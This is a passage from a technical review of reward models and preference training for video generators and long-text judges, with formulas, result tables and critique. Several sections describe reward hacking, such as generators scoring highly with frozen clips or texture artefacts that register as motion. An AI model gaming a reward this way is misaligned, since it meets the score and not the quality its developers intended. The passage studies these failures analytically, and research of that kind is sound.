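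Let $g_f(x)$ be the amount by which the generator in training predicts segment $f$ of clip $x$ better than the reference model does. Let $l_f$ be +1 if the first clip won that segment, −1 if the second did, and 0 for a tie. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{f} l_f\,\big[g_f(x^{(1)}) - g_f(x^{(2)})\big]\right)$$

If the first clip in a five-second pair wins seconds one and two, the second clip wins second three, and the last two seconds are ties, the sum has three terms. The generator learns from the first clip in seconds one and two and from the second clip in second three, and the ties have no effect. The published code differs slightly from this formula. It applies the log-sigmoid to each frame separately and then averages, so a large improvement in one second can't make up for a poor result in another.

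The table gives the results on MotionBench.

| Training | Labelled pairs | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 83.69 | 56.26 | 88.23 |
| Ordinary DPO | 30,000 | 72.55 | 61.20 | 91.45 |
| Matched pairs, one label per clip | 30,000 | 79.95 | 59.84 | 90.98 |
| Matched pairs, one label per second | 10,000 | 84.73 | 61.52 | 91.60 |

DenseDPO restored dynamic degree to its original level, and the one-point increase beyond that is too small to mean much. Subject consistency rose by more than three points without any loss of motion, so this improvement can't be a side effect of stiller clips. Human viewers also saw more motion in DenseDPO's clips than in those from ordinary DPO, and rated the two about equally otherwise.

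DenseDPO used a third of the labelled videos, but annotation took about as long because each pair needs several judgements. More of that work was usable, since more than 80% of the pairs had at least one segment with a winner, while only about a third of the pairs labelled as whole clips had a winner.

The benefit of segment labels seems to come from assigning credit to the right seconds, rather than from people judging short segments more carefully than long clips. To test this, Wu and colleagues combined the segment labels into one majority label per clip and trained on those. The results were almost the same as with ordinary whole-clip labels.

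They also reversed some labels at random and, in other runs, changed the number of labels. These results are for VideoJAM-bench, and the last column is a text-alignment score from VisionReward.

| Segment labels | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 84.16 | 55.85 | 0.770 |
| All labels, unaltered | 85.38 | 60.92 | 0.863 |
| 20% reversed | 84.85 | 58.10 | 0.846 |
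| 40% reversed | 84.27 | 55.42 | 0.782 |
| Half as many | 84.25 | 56.13 | 0.806 |
| Twice as many | 85.55 | 62.02 | 0.882 |

With 40% of the labels reversed, most of the improvement disappeared. Training on only half the labels gave better results, and Wu and colleagues suggest that label quality may matter more than quantity. But the comparison is rather uneven, because reversing 40% of the labels leaves 60 correct labels for every 40 wrong ones, a margin of 20 per 100 labels instead of 100. In a simple average, this is as damaging as throwing away 96% of the labels. Reversing 20% is comparable to throwing away 64%, and that run did better than the one with half the labels.

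Dynamic degree barely changed in any of these runs. Random errors weaken what the generator learns, but they don't favour still clips. The motion bias in ordinary DPO is a consistent error, so collecting more labels of the same kind would reinforce it.

DenseDPO holds motion constant within each pair, so its labels can teach a generator to produce cleaner motion but not more of it. One-second labels can also miss slow changes, because a face that drifts a little each second may look fine in every segment. Wu and colleagues saw reward hacking when they fine-tuned all the generator's weights, so they trained only a small set of added weights and stopped early.

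### Replacing annotators with a model

Labels for short segments are easier to automate than labels for whole clips. Wu and colleagues compared labels from several models with those from their human annotators, leaving out ties. The first four models in the table had already been trained on human judgements of video, while GPT o3 is a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

| Model | Accuracy on five-second clips | Accuracy on one-second segments |
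|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 51.23% | 61.23% |
| LiFT | 55.45% | 65.03% |
| VideoReward | 59.65% | 71.89% |
| VisionReward | 62.11% | 72.45% |
| GPT o3 | 53.45% | 70.03% |
| GPT o3, majority vote over segments | 70.59% | 70.03% |

GPT o3 was only slightly more accurate than chance when it judged whole clips. Its accuracy rose by 17 points when it judged the same clips one second at a time and the results were combined by majority vote. If all five seconds of a clip had the same true winner and the model's errors were independent, 70% accuracy per segment would give 84% per clip. The actual accuracy is lower, as expected, because in many pairs each video wins some segments.

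Because the pairs are matched, the accuracies measure how well the models detect artefacts, and a model that strongly favours static clips could still score well. The matching also makes the task harder than usual. VideoReward was right about 74% of the time on its own benchmark, where the clips came from different generators.

Wu and colleagues improved GPT o3's accuracy on short segments by around 10% by presenting every pair in both orders and counting contradictory answers as ties. The model was good at finding distorted faces and limbs but could not interpret complex actions such as cartwheels, partly because a single second is too short to show one.

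DenseDPO trained on GPT o3's segment labels came close to the version trained on human labels. On VideoJAM-bench, VisionReward gave it 0.842 for text alignment and 0.672 for dynamic degree, compared with 0.863 and 0.680 for the human-labelled version. But the machine-labelled run used all 55,000 video pairs, 5.5 times as many as the human-labelled run, so the labels are not equally good. When Wu and colleagues instead used whole-clip labels from GPT o3 or VisionReward, the dynamic-degree score fell from 0.680 before training to about 0.62, so matched pairs did not fully protect motion when the labels were poor.

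### Correcting for motion in the loss

Other methods keep the ordinary, unmatched pairs and try to compensate for the bias. *Diffusion-APO* slows videos down by dropping frames and interpolating new ones, then uses the results as losing clips in the training data for its ranking models. Pairs made this way account for 10,000 of the 82,000 training pairs. They give a direct signal against slow motion, although a ranking model might learn to spot the interpolation instead.

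Automatic labels can need correcting as much as human ones. In *VideoDPO*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) generated four videos for each of 10,000 prompts, scored them with a combination of automatic measures, and paired the best with the worst. The score includes the amount of motion, but it also includes measures such as subject consistency and motion smoothness, which favour still clips.

In *McSc*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on 121,100 videos with human labels, teaching it to reason about each quality separately and then choose an overall winner. Excluding ties, it agreed with people about 82% of the time on two benchmarks. However, its motion scores had a strong negative correlation with its scores for other aspects of quality, so it tended to pick the stiller clips. They address this bias in the DPO loss.

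Their correction gives the winner and the loser different weights. Let $\Delta$ be the winner's motion score minus the loser's, adding up the differences for object motion and camera motion. The weights are

$$w_{\text{win}} = 0.5 + \sigma(\Delta), \qquad w_{\text{lose}} = 2 - w_{\text{win}}$$

and the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\big[\,w_{\text{win}}\,g(x_{\text{win}}) - w_{\text{lose}}\,g(x_{\text{lose}})\,\big]\right)$$

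where $g$ is again the improvement in prediction over the reference model, now for a whole clip. If both clips move equally, both weights are 1 and this is ordinary DPO. If the winner scores two points lower on motion, its weight drops to 0.62, so the generator learns less from it.

The loser's weight then rises to 1.38. The generator learns less from the still winner, but the higher weight pushes it harder away from the moving loser, which works against the purpose of the correction. The formula alone doesn't determine which effect is stronger. Lowering both weights for such a pair would avoid the problem.

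Yang and colleagues tested the method on VideoCrafter2, an older open generator.

| Training | Dynamic degree | Motion smoothness | Subject consistency | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.50 | 97.73 | 96.85 | 80.44 |
| VideoDPO | 32.64 | 92.18 | 95.69 | 81.93 |
| McSc, object motion only | 40.57 | 96.07 | 96.04 | 83.15 |
| McSc, camera motion only | 38.65 | 95.33 | 96.79 | 82.81 |
| McSc, both | 43.26 | 97.88 | 97.24 | 83.97 |

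VideoDPO raised the VBench total, but dynamic degree fell by almost 10 points. Motion smoothness also fell. Clips with less motion usually score higher on smoothness, so this generator must have developed other faults as well. With both corrections, McSc kept dynamic degree at about its original level and had the highest total.

The comparison with VideoDPO overstates the correction's effect, because McSc also used different labels. A run with McSc's labels and the ordinary DPO loss would isolate that effect, but the dynamic-degree results don't include one. Comparisons with the partial corrections are better evidence, since they use the same labels. Using the object-motion and camera-motion terms together raised dynamic degree by 2.7 points over the object-motion term alone and by 4.6 points over the camera-motion term alone. The weighting therefore seems to help, despite its odd treatment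 of the losing clip.

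## Reward models that measure motion directly

Better labels help only if the reward model has some way to register motion. Many video rewards have none, because they combine the average quality of single frames with the average similarity of neighbouring frames:

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s(x_t) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathrm{sim}(x_t, x_{t+1})$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are the frames, $s$ scores a still image, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight of similarity. Repeating a clip's highest-scoring frame throughout can't lower the first term, because the best frame scores at least as well as the average. The repetition also maximises the second term. If four frames score 6, 7, 8 and 7, repeating the third raises the first term from 7 to 8. So every moving clip has a frozen version that scores at least as well, however good $s$ is and whatever $\lambda$ is.

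Simply rewarding movement would not fix this, because the amount of motion, its smoothness and its physical realism are three different targets. Some variations on a clip of a person walking show the difference.

| Clip | Amount of motion | Smoothness | Physical realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal walk | Normal | High | High |
| The same walk at a fifth of the speed | Low | Very high | Poor, because the pace is wrong |
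| Every second frame dropped and the rest shown twice | About normal | Low | Poor, because the person stutters |
| Feet sliding across the floor | Normal | High | Poor |
| The person standing still | None | Perfect | High, though the clip ignores the prompt |

Researchers have added motion information to rewards in several forms, including frame differences, the paths of tracked points, descriptions of an action's phases, and reconstructions of the body in a physics simulator. Some of these rewards can still give a motionless clip a perfect or near-perfect score.

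### Frame differences as a second input

Li, Gao and colleagues built their motion-aware reward model after finding that their original reward model missed mild damage to motion. The original is based on Qwen3-VL-32B, an open vision-language model, and learned from about 7,700 edits that roughly six people each had rated. They gave it a second input, the change from each frame to the next:

$$\Delta_t = \tanh(x_{t+1} - x_t)$$

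The subtraction applies separately to every pixel and colour. The tanh function leaves small differences almost unchanged (0.1 becomes 0.0997) and limits large ones to 1 (3 becomes 0.995). In a frozen clip, all the differences are zero. In a hold-2 clip, which shows each remaining frame twice, every other difference is zero, so the damage is much easier to detect than in the frames themselves.

The network processes its input in a sequence of blocks and combines the differences with the ordinary image features at the fourth, so all later blocks can relate pixel changes to what the frame contains. This context is necessary because pixel changes don't always reflect motion. A striped shirt that moves slightly produces large differences, a moving patch of plain colour produces almost none, and a flickering lamp produces differences without moving.

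The training loss has three parts:

- **Slowed and frozen clips.** Bradley-Terry pairs set each original edit against its damaged versions from the motion ladder, so the network learns to score the original higher.
- **Fabricated motion.** Other pairs set the original against a copy in which every frame has its own random shift of up to 6 pixels along each axis and rotation of up to 2 degrees. The copy shakes constantly, so a network that had merely learned to reward pixel change would score it too highly.
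- **The anchor.** This term keeps the new scores correlated with the old reward model's scores on ordinary edits, so that the network doesn't forget the rest of what it knew about quality.

Li, Gao and colleagues then removed one component at a time. The last column gives the rank correlation with human ratings of undamaged edits.

| Version | Original scored above hold-2 | Original scored above shaking copy | Correlation with ratings |
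|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| No frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| No fabricated motion | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| No anchor | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

Removing a component mostly damages the ability it was supposed to protect. The held-out set had 30 source videos, so the fall from 100% to 87% is a difference of four videos, but the falls to around 50% are too large to be chance. No run leaves out the slowed and frozen clips, so the table doesn't show how much they contribute.

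A simpler design keeps the old reward model and adds a separate term for how well the edit's motion matches the source video. With this term, a damaged version still scored highest on 31% of ladders, down from 51%. Optimising for the combined reward also overshot, increasing motion by 52% when Li, Gao and colleagues adjusted single clips and by 12% when they trained the editing model.

### How far the ladder results go

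On the 120 VE-Bench ladders, the complete model never scored a damaged version highest (the upper confidence limit for that rate is 3.1%). It also usually ranked the original first for most kinds of damage it had not been trained on: 91% of the time against one long freeze, 100% against several short ones and 95% against slow motion.

The composite reward, which had chosen a damaged version on 97% of the ladders, reached a correlation of 0.55 on the same edits, and 120 edits are too few to distinguish that from 0.57. Agreement with human ratings of ordinary edits is therefore very weak evidence that a reward model will detect a loss of motion.

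When Li, Gao and colleagues trained UniVideo on the new reward, motion ended 1% above its starting level, compared with a 61% fall under the composite. On CogVideoX-2b, it ended 9% above its starting level. These runs used the same few source videos as the earlier ones. UniVideo's prompt-match score didn't change under the new reward, although it had risen by 0.05 under the composite, so motion may have survived partly because the training had little effect overall. Human ratings of the trained models' edits would help settle this, but Li, Gao and colleagues don't report any.

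The ladder also compares versions of the same clip, which is easier than what most training requires. GRPO and best-of-N selection compare separately generated clips, which differ in much more than their motion. Some hold-2 clips scored as high as 0.98, above many undamaged edits of other videos. The reward model is also weaker on fabricated motion, agreeing with human viewers on only 77% of pairs when a clip's movement came from an unrelated video. The only fabricated motion in its training was shaking, which is much cruder.

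### Real video as the standard

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, train rewards without human labels to distinguish the motion in real videos from the motion in generated ones. They first found that fine-tuning can reduce motion even without a reward model. When they fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, an image-to-video model, on real videos with its ordinary training loss, its dynamic degree fell from 67 to 33. Fréchet video distance, a common measure of statistical closeness to real video, improved from 396 to 323 over the same run, so it did not reveal the decline in motion.

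Their short-term reward starts from optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves between neighbouring frames. If an object keeps its brightness as it moves, the following quantity is zero:

$$\delta = \frac{\partial I}{\partial t} + u\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial x} + v\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial y}$$

where $I$ is brightness and $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical speeds. Suppose a surface gets brighter by 3 units per pixel towards the right and moves right at 2 pixels per frame. The brightness at a fixed point then falls by 6 per frame, the second term adds 6, and $\delta$ is zero. If the surface also flickers by 10 units, $\delta$ is 10.

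Rewarding a small $\delta$ would favour frozen clips, where $\delta$ is zero everywhere. Ye and colleagues found that minimising it produced blurry, static videos. Real footage has a nonzero $\delta$ because lighting changes and cameras add noise. The team therefore passes the whole map of $\delta$ values to a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real clips from generated ones.

The long-term reward uses point tracks, since optical flow covers only one step at a time. A tracking network follows 1,024 random points from the first frame, and a second discriminator receives their speeds and visibility and the tracker's confidence. The clips last about two seconds, so "long-term" here means at most that span.

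The reward is the discriminator's log-odds that a clip is real. A 95% probability gives a reward of 2.9, and a 5% probability gives −2.9. For an ideal discriminator trained on equal numbers of real and generated clips, the log-odds equal $\log(p_{\text{real}}/p_{\text{gen}})$, where the ratio is how many times more probable the clip is among real videos than among generated ones. Multiplying the generator's distribution by the exponential of this reward would give the real distribution. The reward therefore favours the amount and kind of motion found in the real clips, and more motion than that lowers the score. Frozen clips should also score low if real clips rarely freeze.

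To train the generator, Ye and colleagues combine two terms:

$$\text{loss} = A(y)\,E(y) + E(x)$$

Here $E$ is the squared error in predicting the noise added to a clip. The generator produces the clip $y$, and $A(y)$ is the clip's reward minus the batch average, so training moves the generator towards clips with above-average rewards and away from the others. The second term is the ordinary loss on a real clip $x$. No gradient passes from the discriminators to the generator, which makes it harder for training to find tiny changes that raise the score.

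| Training of Stable Video Diffusion | VBench appearance | VBench motion | Amount of motion | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.68 | 85.89 | 4.39 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.07 | 76.09 | 2.69 | 1 |
| DenseDPO | 83.73 | 86.03 | 4.34 | 2.4 |
| Flow-GRPO | 83.61 | 86.67 | 4.44 | 19.4 |
| SHIFT | 83.69 | 86.70 | 4.40 | 2.5 |

SHIFT prevented the loss of motion with an eighth of Flow-GRPO's compute, but it hardly improved on the untrained model. Its Fréchet distance stayed at 396, so its videos were no closer to the real ones. The UniVideo run had the same problem, as it preserved motion but left nearly everything else unchanged too. Ye and colleagues gave the reward term a weight of only 0.01, and larger weights led to more reward hacking in their tests.

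### Alternating updates

The discriminators in SHIFT keep learning while the generator trains. In each round, Ye and colleagues generate new clips and make ten passes over them, alternating between discriminator and generator updates. If the generator has learned a trick that the discriminators don't detect, the trick appears in the new clips, which are labelled as generated, so the next discriminator updates should lower its score.

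The comparison with fixed discriminators suggests that alternating updates matter. At the seventh epoch, the two versions had almost the same overall VBench score, about 84.8. By the ninth, the fixed version had dropped to 81.90, even though its reward had risen from −5.15 to −2.22 during training. With alternating updates, the VBench score stayed between 84.6 and 84.8, and the reward remained bounded. The drop happened over two epochs of what seems to be a single run, so its timing may not be typical.

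Other runs show how optimisation can exploit a motion reward. With the short-term reward alone and fixed discriminators, the VBench motion score rose to 91.01, but appearance fell to 81.62. Replacing the discriminator with a smaller network of a different type raised the motion score to 94.72 and lowered appearance to 77.27. Ye and colleagues believe the generator had added texture artefacts that register as movement. Adding the long-term reward to a more stable version of the short-term run raised dynamic degree from 68.54 to 75.93, presumably because points tracked on flickering texture don't follow a believable path.

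### Closeness to the first frame

Aoshima, Shinohara and Park (2025), in *Video Consistency Distance*, address a different fault in image-to-video models. As a clip goes on, its style and objects often drift away from the picture it started from. They train the generator to reduce a distance between the first frame and a randomly chosen later frame $i$:

$$\mathrm{VCD}(x_1,x_i)=\frac{N-i+1}{N}\Big[W(A_1,A_i)+W(P_1,P_i)\Big]$$

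where $N$ is the number of frames. An image network turns each frame into feature maps, and a Fourier transform breaks these maps down into waves. $A$ is the collection of the waves' strengths, and $P$ is the collection of their phases, which describe where the waves line up. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, or how far the values in one collection have to move to match the other. Sliding a picture sideways changes the phases but leaves the strengths almost alone, so the distance tolerates some movement. A change of colour or style affects the strengths much more.

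The distance between identical frames is zero, so a frozen clip gets a perfect score. Aoshima and colleagues added the fraction at the front to discourage still images. In a 51-frame clip, it falls from 0.98 for the second frame to 0.02 for the last, so differences in later frames are penalised less. This reduces the incentive to produce a still clip but doesn't remove it, because zero is still the lowest possible distance for every frame. The weighting also means that the last frames, where drift has had the most time to build up, barely affect the score.

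The results fit this analysis. Fifteen people compared videos from two generators before and after training, and they judged the trained versions more consistent on all three sets of test images. But VBench's dynamic degree and camera-motion scores fell, and Aoshima and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models struggle with large motions. The same people also found the motion more natural after training, but they were told to ignore the prompt when judging naturalness, so a clip could move too little for its prompt without being judged less natural.

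Unlike SHIFT's discriminators, this distance cannot penalise a clip for moving less than a real one would. But it is much simpler, since it needs no real videos and no training of its own, and it may suit scenes in which little should happen. Aoshima and colleagues suggest estimating from the prompt how much motion to expect and adjusting the weighting to match.

### Checking that an action takes place

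People notice even small errors in human bodies, so videos of people reveal the difference between good frames and good motion. *Human detectors are surprisingly powerful reward models* (Ashutosh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HuDA, a reward built from existing networks without further training. Its first part measures how confidently an object detector recognises a person in each frame. Extra limbs and distorted poses reduce this confidence. HuDA adds up the confidence over windows of six frames and keeps the lowest total, so a single bad moment lowers the whole clip's score.

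On its own, this part would give a full score to a video of a person frozen in a perfect pose. It would also reward a backflip video that shows only the take-off, which is the easy part to generate. The second part therefore uses a language model to divide the requested action into five phases, and an image-text model to check whether evenly spaced frames match those phases in order. A still image can match one phase well, but not all five.

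Ashutosh and colleagues compared HuDA with versions that replace or remove the second part. They measured each version's agreement with annotators on pairs of clips, then used GRPO to train the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 model on each reward.

| Reward | Agreement with annotators | Viewers who preferred the HuDA-trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| HuDA | 77.4% | – |
| Detector only | 74.2% | 75% |
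| Detector and match to the whole prompt | 75.5% | 57% |
| Detector and optical flow | 74.8% | 90% |

The four rewards look nearly equivalent on existing clips, but training on them gave very different results. The optical flow reward did worst, although it measures movement most directly. Ashutosh and colleagues explain that optical flow doesn't focus on the person. A generator could presumably raise this reward with camera movement or a busy background.

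The HuDA-trained generators won 73% of comparisons with the baselines on difficult actions such as backflips and 63% on easy ones such as walking. Annotators chose the clip with the better human appearance, so these win rates reflect appearance more than motion. Responses to a separate question showed little change in how faithfully the clips followed their prompts.

### Physical plausibility without much motion

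The reward in *PhyMotion* (2026) tests whether a real body could perform the movement in a video. It reconstructs a three-dimensional body from the video, transfers its movements to a humanoid in a physics simulator, and averages three scores. The first covers the joints, including impossible angles, excessive speeds and limbs that pass through the body. The second covers contact with the ground, such as sliding feet, floating and loss of balance. The third estimates the forces and effort the movement would require.

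Six annotators compared 1,200 pairs of clips for body structure, balance and naturalness of motion. PhyMotion's scores matched their choices about 80% of the time, compared with 50% to 66% for most other measures. The rank correlations differ clearly across these three qualities.

| Measure | What it mainly reflects | Correlation with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| PhyMotion | Physical realism | 0.376 |
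| VBench motion smoothness | Smoothness | 0.252 |
| VideoAlign motion quality | Learned human preference | 0.161 |
| VBench dynamic degree | Amount of motion | −0.135 |

Even the highest correlation is modest. The correlation for dynamic degree is probably negative because large movements are harder to generate, so clips with more motion contain more visible errors.

After training on PhyMotion, a 1.3-billion-parameter generator gained 68 points on an Elo scale calculated from human preferences, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with its earlier version. Its dynamic degree fell from 63.1 to 41.1, and a second generator's fell from 92.8 to 42.0.

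The reward's definition helps explain the loss of motion. A person standing upright without moving has no sliding feet or impossible joint speeds and uses very little effort, so standing still should score close to the maximum. The reward does not measure whether the person does what the prompt describes. Training included a KL penalty, which may have limited the loss of motion.

Some of the lost motion was probably jitter and flailing limbs, which dynamic degree counts like any other movement. The share of clips showing the complete requested action rose from 13.9% to 21.5%, according to an automatic check with Google's Gemini. Human viewers judged about the same share of clips to be well paced as before, but the share they found too slow rose from 3% to 8%.

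The same experiments also used VideoAlign's motion-quality score as a reward. Reinforcement learning on that score lowered dynamic degree from 63.1 to 57.0, whereas Lu and colleagues had raised dynamic degree by 20 points when they used it to weight clips. The two studies used different generators, prompts and training methods, but the drop adds to the doubt about whether Lu and colleagues' gain came from measuring motion.

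Newer work separates these targets more explicitly. In the human study for *SPAR* (2026), a reward for physical behaviour, raters scored plausibility and completion of the described event separately. The videos SPAR selected averaged 4.08 out of 5 for plausibility and 4.32 for completion. A motionless clip could do well on plausibility but not on completion. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) includes a reward that estimates the speed of movement from the frames and penalises artificial slow motion. This reward could catch the slow clips that became more common after training on PhyMotion, but it has no speed to estimate when a person never moves.

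## Reward models for long videos and long texts

The motion rewards described so far cover a few seconds at most. Longer outputs cause problems that would remain even if a reward model judged every short segment perfectly.

A reward model trained on short clips has no labels for the later parts of a long video. If it accepts only 16 frames from a one-minute video, the frames are roughly four seconds apart, and a one-second glitch can fall between them. A single score is also a poor guide for training when the output contains many events. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *WorldCompass* that one score for a long video can't show which parts followed their instructions or when the picture began to deteriorate.

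Cutting the output into short pieces helps with all of these problems. In the DenseDPO experiments, GPT o3 was much more accurate on one-second segments than on whole clips. But some faults can be seen only by comparing distant parts of an output, so they are missed when each piece is judged separately. Lu and colleagues, who used VideoAlign's motion score in training, acknowledge that video rewards miss both jitter and long-range dependencies.

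### A coat that changes colour

Suppose a one-minute video follows a woman in a red coat through a market. She passes behind a stall at second 20, and when she reappears at second 24 her coat is blue. The video has no other errors. If we cut it into fifteen four-second chunks, no chunk contains both colours.

Compare this video, C, with two flawless versions: A, where the coat is red throughout, and B, where it is blue throughout. The first six chunks of C are identical to those of A, and the last nine are identical to those of B. If a reward model scores each chunk separately with a function $s$ and averages the results, the faulty video gets

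$$R(C) = \frac{1}{15}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{6} s(A_k) + \sum_{k=7}^{15} s(B_k)\right]$$

If the reward model scores red and blue coats equally, all three videos get the same score. If it gives 7.2 to every chunk with a blue coat and 7.0 to every other chunk, A scores 7.00, C scores 7.12 and B scores 7.19, so C, which is faulty, beats A, which is flawless. C also wins if a judge compares the two chunk by chunk and the majority decides, because the first six chunks tie and C wins the other nine.

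A more accurate $s$ wouldn't help, because no chunk contains the information. Taking the lowest chunk score instead of the average wouldn't help either, and the drift measure would be zero if every chunk were equally sharp.

Comparing neighbouring frames also fails, because the woman is hidden while the coat changes. It would fail even if the coat faded from red to blue in full view, because a shift of 120 levels on the usual 0–255 scale, spread over 38 seconds at 16 frames per second, is only 0.2 levels per frame. Real generators have similar faults. In a comparison of one-minute videos, *Recency Forcing* (2026) describes how colours drift progressively in Self Forcing's output and how another generator, Infinity-RoPE, gradually loses subject consistency.

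The fault becomes obvious once the reward compares distant chunks. The woman is visible in 14 chunks, which form 91 pairs. In 45 of those pairs, her coat is red in one chunk and blue in the other, but none of the 12 pairs of neighbouring chunks shows this change. Comparing every later chunk with the first one takes only 13 comparisons, and nine of them show it.

A model that receives the whole video could make the same comparison, even from one frame every four seconds, but it might not do so in practice. Most of the direct evidence on how well models judge long inputs comes from text.

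### Long responses

Text can be long in two ways. In a long-response task, the output is long and can contradict itself, such as a story in which a coat is red in chapter one and blue in chapter eight. In a long-context task, the output has to agree with a long input but may be only a sentence, such as the answer to a question about a novel.

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind VBench, tested more than 20 reward models on long responses in *Long-form RewardBench*. They built the benchmark because researchers have begun to use reinforcement learning to train models to write long texts, as in LongWriter-Zero, while earlier benchmarks used responses of tens to hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words). The new benchmark's preferred responses average 3,208 tokens, and the longest has 36,545.

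The tasks are question answering, answering from retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. Outside mathematics, each item has one good response and three worse ones. A reward model passes an item only if it ranks the good one first, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Each mathematics item pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one. In the table, a classifier is a language model with an added layer that outputs a number, and a generative model writes its judgement as text.

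| Reward model | Type | Overall | Writing | Reasoning | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | Classifier | 74.9 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 74.6 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 72.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 74.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Classifier | 74.4 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 73.6 | 72.2 | 90.2 | 77.2 |
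| GPT-4o | Generative | 60.9 | 56.9 | 73.1 | 64.9 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models are significantly weaker on long responses than on ordinary ones, but their scores support a smaller gap. Many of the classifiers they tested reach about 90 on the original RewardBench. However, that benchmark uses pairs, so guessing scores 50%. RewardBench 2 is a closer comparison because most of its items, like those in the long-response test, have one good response out of four. No model in the table scores more than 4 points higher on RewardBench 2 than on the long-response test.

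The labels also limit what the benchmark can measure. Outside mathematics, GPT-4o wrote the criteria and scored the responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the choices. If both models missed a coat that changes colour in a 10,000-token story, a reward model that missed it too would not lose points. The preferred responses are also longer on average (2,779 tokens against 2,090 in the writing task), so a reward model could gain some points just by favouring longer responses.

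Generative models did much worse when they scored each response separately than when they chose among four, with GPT-4.1 falling from 74.6 to 53.1. Huang and colleagues explain that these models often give different responses the same score, which the benchmark counts as an error. Many training methods need a separate score for each output, so the higher figure can overstate how useful a judge would be for training.

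To see whether an error's position matters, they generated responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens for 100 instructions. They then inserted a false or harmful statement into one copy of each response and a harmless counterpart at the same place in the other. Each response has one possible position per 1,000 tokens, which gives 7,200 pairs over the two kinds of error.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier. GPT-4o was less accurate on longer responses, and it missed errors in the middle more often than errors near the beginning or end. The classifier performed about equally well at all lengths but was better at detecting errors near the end. The researchers suggest that it learns to give more weight to later text because the two texts in a training pair share the same prompt and differ only after it.

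This test gives little evidence about whether a reward model would detect the error with the coat. GPT-4o wrote the false statements to fit the text immediately around them, whereas a blue coat in chapter eight is wrong only because it contradicts chapter one. A test for contradictions would have to vary the distance between the two statements as well as their positions.

Huang and colleagues sorted the responses from 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length and trained both classifier and generative reward models on each group. Response length hardly affected the classifiers' accuracy, but the generative models did better after training on longer text.

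### Training a judge to use a long context

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces Long-RewardBench, a benchmark with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. A judge either picks the better of two responses or ranks up to four. The labels come from automatic measures suited to each task, such as word overlap with a reference summary.

In early tests on two kinds of task, four generative judges mostly did well with contexts under 1,000 tokens, but at 4,000 tokens all four scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so ignoring the context can't be the only problem. Tang and colleagues found that judges often failed to answer in the required format and sometimes gave explanations that contradicted their choices. Llama-3.3, a 70-billion-parameter judge, scored 0% on a reasoning task at 128,000 tokens, which seems to reflect a failure to give valid answers more than poor judgement.

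The collapse did not occur in every case either. On the pairwise part of the full benchmark, the same model scored 74.9% at 4,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 80.8% at 128,000 tokens.

Tang and colleagues' training method avoids asking any model to label a very long context:

1. Take a long document with a question and several candidate responses, and find the few passages needed to judge them.
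2. Have a strong model judge the responses using only those passages, since it is more reliable on short inputs.
3. Put the discarded passages back until the context reaches the target length. They are irrelevant to the question, so the judgement should still hold.
4. Fine-tune the judge on these examples, mixed with ordinary short ones so that it keeps its existing skills.
5. Have several strong reward models score each response separately and explain their scores. The scores they agree on most determine the preferred response. An explanation that supports this result becomes a winner, and explanations from judgements with little agreement become losers.
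6. Train the judge on these explanations with a variant of DPO.

The loss in the last step is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|J_w|}\log\pi(J_w) - \frac{\beta}{2|J_l|}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\log\pi\big(J_l^{(j)}\big) - \gamma\right)$$

where $J_w$ is the winning judgement with its explanation, the two $J_l^{(j)}$ are losing ones, and $|J|$ is length in tokens. Dividing by length matters because a long explanation has a low probability simply for having many tokens. The constant $\gamma$, set to 2.5, is the margin by which the winner should lead. Unlike ordinary DPO, this loss needs no reference model. The whole procedure takes at most 36 hours on eight GPUs for each judge.

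| Judge | Long-RewardBench before | After step 4 | After step 6 | Original RewardBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 27.5 | 38.6 | 43.7 | 84.4, 84.3 |
| Selene-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 36.1 | 37.8 | 82.1, 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.0 | 35.7 | 40.5 | 70.6, 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 | 38.6 | 43.9 | 81.5, 78.1 |

Random choice would score 37.5, so all four judges started below chance, and the best finished about 6 points above it. Much of the gain must therefore come from learning to give a valid answer. Con-J-Qwen2-7B's accuracy on 128,000-token pairs rose from 0.8% to 73.9%, and the starting figure is too low to be explained by poor choices between two responses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.9 overall, so the trained judges compare well with a much more expensive model. On pairs sorted by length, however, the untrained Qwen2.5-72B had the highest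 average.

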